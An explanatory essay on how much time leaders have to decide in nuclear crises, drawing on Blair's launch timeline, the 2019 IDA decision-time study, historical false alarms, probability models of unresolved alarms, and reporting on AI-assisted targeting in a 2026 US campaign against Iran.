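# Ways to lengthen decision time in military crises, and what they cost in deterrence

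## How much time do leaders have to decide in a military crisis?

A national leader in a military crisis often has to choose before the facts are clear. The decision window is the time between when the leader learns of a threat and when some option is no longer available. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), the retired US general Jack Shanahan writes that leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate in some nuclear crises and only minutes in others.

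Since the Cold War, governments and researchers have proposed lengthening these short windows by making missiles slower to fire, setting up hotlines between capitals, requiring leaders to consult others before they act, and signing treaties that keep forces apart. Most of these ideas raise concerns about deterrence, which means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would lose more than it would gain. A government that needs longer to respond may look easier to attack. But speed is also dangerous, because two sides that could each gain by striking first have a reason to hurry. Much of the dispute over decision time is about whether a given delay would strengthen or weaken crisis stability, the condition in which neither side would gain by striking first during a crisis.

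The dispute has recently extended to artificial intelligence. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, report that General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, told Congress in 2025 that AI was "central" to modernising the command system. He also said that humans would keep the final decision on nuclear use. A leader who takes advice from such a system needs time to question the advice as well as hear it.

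Leaders have the least time to decide if they want the option of launch on warning, which means launching a retaliatory strike after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. (US officials often call this "launch under attack", though some writers reserve that phrase for a launch that follows stronger evidence, such as detection by a second kind of sensor or a first detonation.) The alternative is riding out an attack and retaliating with the forces that survive. A state can plan on that only if it has survivable forces, meaning weapons an enemy cannot expect to destroy in a first strike, such as missile submarines at sea.

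### From a missile launch to an order

The American procedure is the best documented. Only the president may order the use of US nuclear weapons, and the law does not require him to consult anyone. Mackenzie Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces this rule of sole authority to a policy that the National Security Council adopted in 1948. The president receives warnings and sends orders through nuclear command and control, which consists of sensors, communications, people and procedures. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it includes 250 ground, space and airborne systems, many of which the Pentagon is now replacing.

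*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute timeline of what would follow a Russian missile launch. The timeline is not an official schedule but a reconstruction by one analyst, Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a disarmament specialist at Princeton.

A long-range missile's engines burn for four to seven minutes and give off a plume of heat, which infrared satellites detect about a minute after launch. The satellites send the data at once to warning teams at several command centres. The most important at this stage are NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace warning command in Colorado, and Strategic Command in Nebraska. By minute four, their teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America. The teams weigh the sensor data against the state of the world, since a large attack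 in a quiet week is harder to believe than one during a war.

If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president between minutes four and nine and connect whichever advisers they can reach. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that the report normally goes from junior to senior officials, who try to confirm it before they bring in the president. In a massive surprise attack, the officers in charge would probably skip those steps. The Congressional Research Service (2024) lists the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff among those on the call, but Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join in time, in both exercises and real events, and that they only listen unless the president asks for their views. The head of Strategic Command then takes about a minute, by Blair's account, to brief the president on the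 threat, the possible responses and their consequences.

Ground radars then provide a second check on the satellite warning. The United States has five radar sites, in Greenland, the United Kingdom, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, which could detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch. American practice is to require both kinds of detection because the satellites rely on infrared signals and the radars on echoes, so the two are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

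The public accounts are hard to reconcile on whether a warning needs confirmation from a second sensor system. Saltini and colleagues write that the system triggers an alert only when two independent sensor systems have detected a threat. In Blair's timeline, the president learns of the attack from satellite data and is already weighing a response when radar confirms it between minutes 10 and 15. Both accounts could be true if the early call counts as a notice and the formal attack assessment comes later. Even so, Knight-Boyle warns that a president under this pressure might order a launch before data from the ground radars arrived.

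In Blair's timeline, the president deliberates from minute 10 to minute 17. When the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes, the Pentagon's command centre opens a formal decision conference. A military aide who is always nearby carries a briefcase with a book of planned strikes. The president may choose one of these or ask planners for a new one, although in a crisis they could put together only a small strike from scratch. He may also order no strike and wait to see whether the warheads land.

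If the president chooses a strike, he proves his identity with a code, which takes about half a minute. The command centre puts the order into a very short coded message and sends it between minutes 18 and 20. Crews check the message against their own codes, unlock their missiles and send the launch signals by minute 22. The land-based missiles then leave their silos over five minutes. The first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30.

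American submarines begin launching missiles at minute 35 to 40 on this timeline, after the first warheads have landed, and bombers based in the United States start releasing their weapons 8 to 12 hours after the Russian launch. So only the missiles in silos have to be launched before the incoming warheads arrive.

### A time budget

The whole sequence, from detecting an attack to firing missiles in response, has to fit within the attacking missiles' flight time. In *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, Brown and Lewis start with a flight time of just under 30 minutes between Russia and the United States, then subtract the time it takes to fire American missiles, which is 2 minutes for land-based missiles and 12 for those on submarines. That leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes, respectively, for everything else, including detecting the attack.

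We can take the subtraction further using Blair's timings. The 2 and 12 minutes in the table are assumed to start when crews receive the order, which matches Blair's 2 minutes for land-based crews.

| What uses up the time | Minutes | Left (land-based missiles) | Left (submarine missiles) | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight of the attacking missile, as a ceiling | 30 | 30 | 30 | Brown and Lewis |
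| Firing US missiles after crews have the order | 2 or 12 | 28 | 18 | Brown and Lewis |
| Detection, assessment, notification and briefing | 10 | 18 | 8 | Blair |
| Checking the president's identity and sending the order | 3 | 15 | 5 | Blair |
| Getting the whole land-based force out of its silos | 5 | 10 | not needed | Blair |

A president who wanted to launch every land-based missile before the first warhead landed would therefore have about ten minutes at most to decide. If the warheads arrived at minute 27 instead of 30, he would have seven, which is Blair's figure. The submarine column matters less because an attack on the silos would not hit submarines at sea, but the column would matter to a president who feared that the attack would cut him off from them.

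The time between the president's decision and the launch seems to have changed little in half a century. In a 1975 report collected by the National Security Archive (2019), RAND, a research organisation with close ties to the US Air Force, estimated that missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the decision. In Blair's sequence, the first missiles leave their silos five minutes after the decision.

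Published estimates of how long the president would have to decide run from two minutes to twelve. Brown and Lewis quote "at most twelve minutes" from a 2012 report by the disarmament group Global Zero. The Japan Times (2017) gave Blair's own earlier figure as at most ten. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) reports that analysts expect less than ten minutes, and quotes Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, as saying that the system is "not designed to debate the decision." The lowest estimate, two to three minutes at best, comes from a timeline that the James Martin Center, a nonproliferation institute, made for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* (2016).

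Part of this spread probably depends on how much evidence the president waits for. If radar confirmation comes at minute 15 of Blair's timeline and the order has to go out at minute 17, a president who waited for confirmation would have two minutes left to decide. All of these figures are estimates, because no president has gone through the procedure with a real attack on the way.

All of them also assume that the president wants to launch the silo missiles before an enemy can destroy them, which he is not obliged to do. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that defenders of the present posture make this point too, and add that the United States has forces that could survive an attack. The deadline applies only to launching the silo missiles, and the president could still retaliate with submarines after it has passed.

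The Congressional Research Service estimates that missiles from submarines near the American coast might arrive in about half the time, or 15 minutes. Warning and briefing would take ten of those minutes, the order three and the crews two, leaving the president no time to decide. Officers could call the president sooner. If they reached him at minute four, the earliest point on Blair's timeline, and briefed him for one minute, he would have five minutes before it was too late to launch even the first silo missile. Blair also thinks that stealthy cruise missiles fired by submarines off the coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets, which would leave the president no time to decide before they hit.

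Neighbouring states have even less time. A ballistic missile coasts under gravity for most of its flight, so over short distances a textbook formula can roughly estimate the flight time: t = √(2R/g), where R is the range and g the acceleration of gravity, for a missile on the path that needs the least speed. For the roughly 700 kilometres between Islamabad and New Delhi, this gives about 380 seconds, a little over six minutes. The formula omits air resistance and the powered climb, and a missile on a flatter path could arrive sooner.

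The six minutes that India and Pakistan would have are less than an American president would lose before he could begin to decide. Both countries also place nuclear decisions under bodies led by their prime ministers, and these could hardly assemble in six minutes, let alone debate. Saltini and colleagues note that both countries keep their command centres close to the seat of government, which raises the concern that a single strike could disable them. Nearly all the time these two states could use to decide comes in the days before a launch or after the first weapon has detonated.

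### Windows of hours and days

Public discussion focuses mostly on the case where missiles are already in flight, but leaders may be more likely to face other situations. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) is the most direct official attempt to identify which situations create time pressure and how much. Congress asked for the study in the defence authorisation act for 2019. The House of Representatives first wanted an inquiry into relying less on launch under attack, but it compromised with the Senate on a study of the benefits and risks of giving the president more time. In December 2018 the Pentagon assigned the study to the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a federally funded research centre, which delivered its report, with a classified annex, in June 2019.

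Chambers and colleagues read the internal documents on presidential decision-making and interviewed 33 experts, including retired heads of Strategic Command and serving and former officials from the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department. They presented their ideas at a workshop, then tried them out in two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a scenario. They call many of their conclusions subjective and say later research should involve more former senior political leaders. The findings are best read as the considered opinion of people who ran the system or worked close to it, not as evidence of how a president would behave.

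The study separates windows of a few minutes from windows of hours or a few days, and describes three situations that could produce them.

The team judges the most likely scenario to be a regional war in which an enemy has already used a nuclear weapon and the United States wants to restore deterrence. In one example, Russia is fighting over the Baltic states and fires nuclear weapons in the hope of splitting NATO or paralysing its leaders. US leaders would want to respond before the enemy struck again, and would worry that the enemy was fortifying its positions and that allied support might collapse. These pressures build over hours or days, with no fixed deadline. The president could keep deliberating, but the military and political harm from delay would grow.

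Another situation arises when the United States wants to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they are used. In a crisis with North Korea, for example, intelligence might show that mobile launchers were about to leave their bases for places where they would be much harder to find. If there were clear signs of an imminent launch, leaders would have minutes or hours to decide. The team expects that the signs would more often be ambiguous and that nobody could tell how much time was left. Against Russia or China, the United States could not count on destroying enough weapons to escape heavy retaliation, so it would normally be less tempted to try.

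In the remaining situation, the one the time budget describes, leaders use weapons before an enemy destroys them. This can happen only if they are warned that some forces are under threat, cannot move those forces to safety, and can fire them in time. Bombers can take off and submarines at sea can evade, but missiles in silos can do neither. Chambers and colleagues call this case "the most dangerous but least likely." They think it is dangerous because the existence of the United States would be at stake, and unlikely because only a massive strike that seemed to be succeeding would create much pressure to hurry. A small attack would leave hundreds of land-based missiles as well as the submarines. In 2019 only Russia had enough weapons to consider a massive strike, and it could not reliably find American submarines.

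The "least likely" ranking is a judgment by experts that nobody can check against a record of such attacks. It also covers only real attacks, and a false alarm could leave leaders just as little time to decide. The team rates a mistaken mass launch as extremely improbable too, partly because officers have caught every past false warning before it required a presidential decision.

Survivable submarines reduce the pressure to decide quickly, but a president still needs working communications to give them orders. If he believed that the command system was fragile, or that he might be killed in the attack, he could feel pushed to decide early. For this reason Chambers and colleagues regard a strike on the national leadership as the most worrying threat to decision time, particularly one with cruise missiles or manoeuvring glide vehicles, which present warning systems track poorly.

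### Four ways to relieve time pressure

A leader with little time to decide may order a strike based on false or incomplete information, or may fail to act while action could still help. Chambers and colleagues take both risks seriously, so they do not treat delay as good in itself. They sort the remedies into four kinds.

Leaders could gain time by noticing an enemy's preparations before launch, so that advisers meet and planners start work earlier. Better missile sensors would add less, because the missile's flight time sets the limit and even perfect detection would gain only seconds or minutes. Leaders could also use the time they have better, through rehearsed advisers, simpler briefings and communications that keep the conference connected. These steps leave the forces unchanged and weaken deterrence only slightly.

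A government can also reduce the need to hurry by making sure its weapons and communications would survive an attack. A president who knows they would survive can wait with less risk. Conventional weapons that can reach the same targets quickly have a similar effect in some regional crises. Survivable forces can both lengthen decision time and strengthen deterrence, since an enemy gains little from striking them, but new submarines, mobile missiles and command posts are expensive.

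The remaining approach is to remove the fast option, by policy or by physically changing the weapons. This stops leaders from using it in haste, but also in an emergency. The IDA team recommends against it, arguing that enemies and allies would notice the option was gone.

The study's scope excludes arms control, dialogue between rivals and other means of managing a crisis. Its options therefore don't include hotlines or treaties, although these might keep a leader from facing such a short window in the first place. The study also cautions that haste is only one source of bad nuclear decisions. Mistaken assumptions, groupthink and information overload can also lead to bad decisions, and some of these may do as much harm when leaders have three days as when they have ten minutes.

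## Does more time lead to better decisions?

Anyone who proposes giving leaders more time to decide assumes that they will choose better with it. The usual evidence is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President John F. Kennedy learned on the morning of 16 October that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba, and he settled on a naval blockade on the afternoon of 20 October. He secretly recorded many of his meetings during the crisis, so historians can trace how his advisers' opinions changed.

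On the first day, most of the group expected to bomb the sites. Towards the end of the first meeting, Kennedy said the United States was certainly going to take out the missiles. The main question left was how much else to attack. At that evening's meeting his brother Robert, the attorney general, wondered whether some incident, like the sinking of the battleship *Maine* in 1898, might give the United States a reason to intervene. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, described a blockade at the same meeting, but it had little support yet.

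On Thursday George Ball, a senior State Department official, compared a surprise air strike to Pearl Harbor, and Robert Kennedy took up the argument. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, preferred a blockade and wanted to leave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, room to retreat. That night the president dictated a note saying that opinion had moved during the day from a first strike to a blockade. Small groups then wrote out the competing plans and criticised each other's drafts.

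In his memoir *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy wrote that the group advising President Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis would have taken a much riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours. Later historical evidence supports him. The Soviet force in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which the advisers did not know, and it might have used them against an American invasion.

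The extra time did not bring all of Kennedy's advisers to agree. On Friday the Joint Chiefs of Staff were still pressing for an air attack, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, went back to supporting one. Kennedy could wait only because the Soviet government did not know that the Americans had found the sites. The delay also gave Soviet crews more time to work, and by the second weekend the CIA judged that most of the medium-range missile sites were operational.

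### July 1914

European governments had longer to decide in 1914 and still went to war. Thirty-seven days passed between the killing of Archduke Franz Ferdinand of Austria-Hungary on 28 June and Britain's declaration of war on Germany on 4 August. The leaders who might have prevented a general war could not make use of much of that time because they did not know how serious the crisis would become. Austria-Hungary obtained a promise of German support in early July but waited until 23 July to send Serbia an ultimatum, with 48 hours to reply.

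Mobilisation timetables then broke the remaining days into short deadlines. To mobilise, an army called up its reservists and moved them to the frontier by rail, on schedules prepared over years by staff officers. A country that started late might face a fully mobilised enemy before its own army was ready. Tsar Nicholas II of Russia approved general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the German emperor, Wilhelm II, and approved it again the next day. His generals and his foreign minister had insisted that a partial mobilisation would disrupt a general one.

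Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilise, so each day of Russian mobilisation left Germany less time to win in the west. On 31 July Germany gave Russia 12 hours to stop, and declared war the next day. Kaiser Wilhelm then received a mistaken report that Britain might keep France neutral, and asked to send the whole army east instead. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men.

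Historians disagree about how much the timetables mattered. A. J. P. Taylor blamed them for the war. Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders wanted a war or were at least ready to risk one, in which case a few more days of talks would have changed little. If Taylor was right, the leaders of 1914 lacked crisis stability more than they lacked time, because each feared that waiting would help the other side. By contrast, Kennedy could wait four days and still bomb the missile sites.

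### Four false alarms

Leaders who have only minutes to decide need that time mainly to find out whether the attack is real. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD falsely reported a large Soviet missile attack. The same warning appeared at Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, and at the Pentagon's main and backup command centres. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the warning's appearance at several sites made a local fault seem unlikely, and the pattern matched an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles.

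Missile crews went on heightened alert, and at least ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, without the president on board. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the scare lasted six minutes, by which time satellite data had shown no missiles.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, traces the alarm to software that simulated a Soviet attack. Staff were using it to test NORAD's computers when it somehow got into the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged the exact failure could not be reproduced.

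The alarms of June 1980 began in a different part of the system, a NORAD computer that sent routine messages normally reporting "000" missiles launched. On 3 June some of the zeros turned into twos, and Strategic Air Command read that 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles were on their way. Bomber crews started their engines. Commanders called off further action because the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual.

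Finding the fault took much longer than dismissing the alarm. NORAD kept its computers running for three days until the same error recurred on 6 June, and bomber crews again prepared to take off. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, but Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that NORAD had been unable to reproduce the chip's failure in tests.

One of these alarms nearly reached Carter. Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, recounted that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, woke to a call reporting 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive placed the episode in November 1979, while *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) dates it to 3 June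 1980. The number 2,200 would fit the June fault, in which twos replaced zeros.

The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a satellite system in service for only nine months reported several missiles launched from the United States. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs what followed. The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the visual image from the satellite did not confirm a launch. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as false, reasoning that a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve far more missiles, and that the new system was unreliable. Investigators later found that the system's software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

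In January 1995 a Russian radar correctly detected a large scientific rocket that Norway had launched towards the North Pole. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the notice had probably not reached the radar operators. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase to confer with military leaders. Podvig doubts this account because no disinterested source has confirmed it and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the device to Yeltsin the day after the launch.

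### Safeguards or luck

Chambers and colleagues find reassurance in the American record, in which no false warning ever required a presidential decision. A column in Warrior Maven makes the same argument, citing an October 1980 Senate report that found the military had never convened a missile attack conference, the call that brings in the president. Brown told Carter that further false alerts were possible but that the people reading the data would prevent any irreversible step.

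Podvig also thinks that writers have somewhat exaggerated the danger of 1983. Soviet leaders could technically have launched on data from the warning system alone, but that would have been extremely risky, and the standard procedure did not rely on it. They would first issue a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order, and the General Staff would then normally wait until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. Petrov's superiors would probably have recognised the error without him, because false alarms reached them fairly often and operators distrusted the system. More reliable equipment might weaken this useful distrust.

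Others attribute the same outcomes to good luck. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that officials' complacency disturbed him. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argues that officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless individual and so avoided asking whether the system had a deeper flaw. He also warns that an alarm during a real confrontation, or alongside a Soviet missile test, might have ended worse. A Hudson Institute paper on decision time quotes his phrase "the catch 22 of close calls," which means that people can treat a caught error as proof of safety or of danger.

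A record without failures is weak evidence that the failure rate is low. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) treat every possible failure rate as equally likely, then adjust for the number of alarms that passed without a failure. After n such alarms, the average estimate of the failure rate is 1/(n + 2). From 1977 to 1983, the United States had six alarms serious enough for a threat assessment conference, the stage before the president joins. None went further, which gives an estimate of 1/8.

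Six successes give an estimated 12.5% (1/8) chance that the next serious alarm would reach the president, though a true rate as high as a third would still be consistent with the record. Knowledge of the safeguards could justify a much lower starting estimate, but the confidence would then come from that knowledge, because six alarms are too few to support it.

### How a few minutes change the risk

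In the 1980s several researchers tried to calculate the combined effect of false alarms and short decision times. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's alarm data and assumed that the superpowers would adopt launch on warning in a serious crisis. They concluded that an alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises.

The argument depends on thousands of minor events that the public never hears about. When a sensor picks up a possible launch, operators hold a missile display conference to identify it. Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) reports 43 to 255 of these conferences a year from 1977 to 1983. Operators usually resolved them within minutes. In the model, the danger comes from an alarm that is still unexplained when leaders run out of time to launch.

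A crisis makes an unexplained alarm more dangerous. According to Blair, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and any two of the three could justify high confidence that an attack was under way. In a crisis the intelligence would already point towards war, so one false signal from the satellites or radars could be enough to justify that confidence. NORAD also worried that an unexplained sensor failure might be sabotage, and was prepared to count it as a sign of attack.

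Barrett and colleagues use the same basic relation between alarms and time. If the time to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution with a mean of y minutes, the chance that the alarm is still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/y). For illustration, the table assumes a mean of 3 minutes, which is within their range of 1 to 6. It also shows the chance of at least one unresolved alarm during a 30-day crisis, assuming that alarms arrive independently and at a constant rate. US forces stayed on raised alert for 30 days in 1962.

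| Minutes available | One alarm still unresolved | At least one in 30 days (43 alarms a year) | At least one in 30 days (255 alarms a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13.5% | 38% | 94% |
| 12 | 1.8% | 6% | 32% |
| 30 | 0.0045% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

Under these assumptions, increasing the time from 6 minutes to 12 removes almost nine-tenths of the unresolved alarms. The table also shows why a long crisis is dangerous even if each alarm is short. The days Kennedy spent deliberating, and the weeks of alert that followed, gave the warning system more chances to produce an error at a bad moment.

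The type of missile matters as much as the alarm rate. Wallace and colleagues' best guess was that, if the United States were willing to act on one kind of sensor, it would have about 20 minutes to decide against long-range missiles from Russia, but only 3¼ minutes against missiles from submarines. If alarms took a mean of 3 minutes to resolve, about a third would still be unresolved after 3¼ minutes. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, once took a call about a missile apparently fired from a submarine off the coast of Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*, he said the false alarm made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

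These figures depend on assumptions that critics attacked at the time. In her master's thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, US Navy lieutenant Marsh (1985) objected that an earlier version of the model by Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey counted every display conference as a false alarm. Many of those conferences concerned real Soviet test launches, and conferences had become more frequent partly because sensors had improved. She also objected that the model treated retaliation as automatic once time ran out, although officers and the president would still have to choose it. In her own model, accidental war was still significantly more likely under launch on warning than under a policy of waiting for stronger evidence.

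Barrett and colleagues drop the assumption that leaders launch automatically and let them decline to retaliate. No leader is known to have received a full attack warning during a US–Russian crisis, so they allow any probability from 0 to 1 that a leader would launch. Their only case from outside a crisis is Yeltsin in 1995, the episode Podvig doubts. They estimate the yearly chance of an inadvertent war at 2% on average, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. Because that range is so wide, the model is more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting a war.

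The exponential curve probably overstates the benefit of long decision windows, because it treats all alarms as equally hard to resolve, when some have obvious causes and others are baffling. If nine alarms in ten took an average of 1 minute 40 seconds to resolve and the rest averaged 15 minutes, the overall mean would still be 3 minutes, but the chance that an alarm is unresolved after 30 minutes would rise from 0.0045% to about 1.4%. Extra minutes would then help least with the alarms most likely to mislead a president.

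Alarms can also overlap, which the table leaves out. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told Brzezinski that launches from near the Kurile Islands had led to a threat conference because one missile's possible track covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* notes that the Soviet Union was testing 50 to 60 missiles a year in this period. If a test had coincided with the chip failure, the sensors would have detected a real missile while officers were relying on the lack of any detection to rule out an attack.

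Designers can gain time by having a warning system report sooner, but it will then produce more false alarms. The Nautilus Institute (2026), summarising a Strategic Command instruction on missile warning, describes a doctrine for regional attacks of accepting possible false warnings in exchange for time to alert forces. That may be sensible if the response is to send troops to shelter. But a leader considering nuclear retaliation would have more alarms to resolve in the extra minutes.

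### A simulated launch decision

The models are based on the assumption that people will use the available minutes to reason. Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg tested this in virtual reality. They collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington from September to December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security.

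Each participant in the simulation plays a US president who learns of an incoming attack. ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a reporter's account, describes sensors detecting 299 missiles from Russia, probably heading for the American missile silos. The national security adviser is stuck in traffic, and the military aide who carries the strike plans says nothing. *15 Minutes to Save the World*, from Kütt's institute, IFSH, adds that the president has 15 minutes to respond and that the retaliatory options would kill between 5 and 45 million people.

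Weiner (2024) described the work in *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* as one experiment and two controlled observations. She said the results cast doubt on whether any US president would weigh the choice as rationally as deterrence theory and American policy assume. In *Nuclear Biscuit*, Weiner and Kütt (2025) have since released transcripts of participants' actions and the interviews that followed, so other researchers can check her interpretation.

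The study is better evidence of how pressure affects decisions than of how time does. If every participant had the same 15 minutes, the study cannot show how much better they would have done with 30. Students and policy staff have not rehearsed the procedure as a president might have, and they know that nobody will die. The disarmament group Global Zero helped create the simulation and, in *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR*, used its 2020 showing to argue for ending launch on warning.

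The options presented to a leader may matter as much as the time available. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, an essay on decision research, reports that many people in experiments choose not to launch when that option is explicit. When it isn't listed, most choose some form of retaliation, even if they are deeply uneasy about it. Listing "wait" among the options in a president's briefing could therefore help more than allowing another two minutes to decide without that option.

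### What extra time does not fix

Kennedy's record shows that time alone does not ensure a good decision. In April 1961, after nearly three months in office and many meetings, he approved a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, where Cuban forces defeated them within three days. The psychologist Irving Janis made this a leading example of groupthink, the tendency of a close group to suppress doubts for the sake of agreement. He used the missile crisis, which involved many of the same people, as a counterexample. During that crisis, Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that others would speak freely, and he had advisers argue against each other's plans.

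A mistaken assumption can also survive weeks of study. In September 1962 American intelligence agencies examined the Soviet build-up in Cuba and judged that Moscow was unlikely to put nuclear missiles there. Photographs from a spy plane, rather than further discussion, corrected that judgment a month later.

Positions can harden while officials deliberate. Five days after the 1979 alarm, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote privately to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger." Senior State Department officials opposed rushing a reply, but hard-liners in the administration prevailed, and the administration replied that the Soviet message was "inaccurate and unacceptable." Moscow answered that this was not satisfactory. Although nobody was in a hurry, the exchange left relations worse than a quick acknowledgement might have.

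Delay can also help an enemy who expects it. In the regional war that Chambers and colleagues consider most likely, the attacker may be counting on a slow response from Washington and its allies. If the enemy knew that the decision procedure was slow, an attack could become more tempting. The president would then have longer to decide how to respond, but a faster procedure might have deterred the war.

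## How does consulting an AI advisor change the time a leader needs?

An AI advisor is an AI system that assesses a situation, or proposes or compares courses of action, for a leader who still makes the decision. It might be a language model that answers questions in ordinary prose, or software that merges intelligence from many sources and ranks possible targets. It can give a leader more time to decide by doing in minutes what a staff does in hours. But consulting it also takes time, because the leader has to question the advice and find out what it is based on. If an opponent has similar software and acts sooner, the leader may have less time to decide.

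The evidence for these effects is uneven. The US military used AI to help prepare targets in its 2026 war with Iran, and people familiar with the work have described how much staff time it saved. In nuclear command, AI is still mostly limited to modernisation plans like those General Cotton described, and there is no public evidence that any president or prime minister has consulted an AI advisor about using nuclear weapons. It is so far conjecture that AI on both sides would leave all leaders less time to decide.

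### Faster warning

In a missile attack, AI could save time only on the steps that people now carry out. Blair's timeline leaves three minutes between the first satellite detection and the warning teams' report, so software that assessed the data instantly would save at most three minutes. That is still a lot for a president who has seven minutes. Officers would still have to reach the president and brief him, and ground radars could not confirm the attack any earlier, because the missiles first have to rise above the horizon.

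AI might also sort false tracks from real ones. In the exponential model of false alarms, the risk depends on the ratio between the time available and the average time an alarm takes to resolve. If software halved that average from 3 minutes to 1.5, the chance that an alarm was still unresolved after 6 minutes would fall from 13.5% to 1.8%. Doubling the time available to 12 minutes would have the same effect.

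The gain is much smaller if the software speeds up only the easy cases. With the earlier mix of nine easy alarms to each hard one, about 9.2% of alarms would be unresolved after six minutes. Software that halved the time for the easy alarms and did nothing for the hard ones would lower this only to 6.8%.

During the false alarm of November 1979, an AI system reading the same display as the officers would have received the same simulated attack, and would have needed separate access to the satellite data to dismiss it. An AI system that filters out false alarms can also discard a real missile track, and tuning it to reject more false alarms makes that error more likely.

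### Targeting in the war with Iran

The best-documented case of AI saving military staff time comes from a conventional war, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence for planners and commanders.

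A staff used to need hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. People familiar with the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven helped condense much of this work into minutes, as Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* recounts. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

The places they hit included the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards compound, and American targeting records still listed it as a military site.

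The records were years out of date. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post analysis of satellite images that dated the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and found a play area visible by 2017. An intelligence analyst reportedly noticed some of the changes as early as 2019, but The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that the analyst recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

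Several reports describe hurried checking. CNN's sources, in a report carried by KEYT, said senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these warnings appeared in the platform staff used to develop targets. Bloomberg's sources said the campaign's speed and scale left less time to finalise targets, and that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams had reviewed the site. All these sources are anonymous, and some may have spoken to both newsrooms, but their accounts of the haste agree.

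AI's role is less certain. According to Bloomberg's sources, some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Several outlets repeat this claim, but they all draw on Bloomberg. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. The New Indian Express points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

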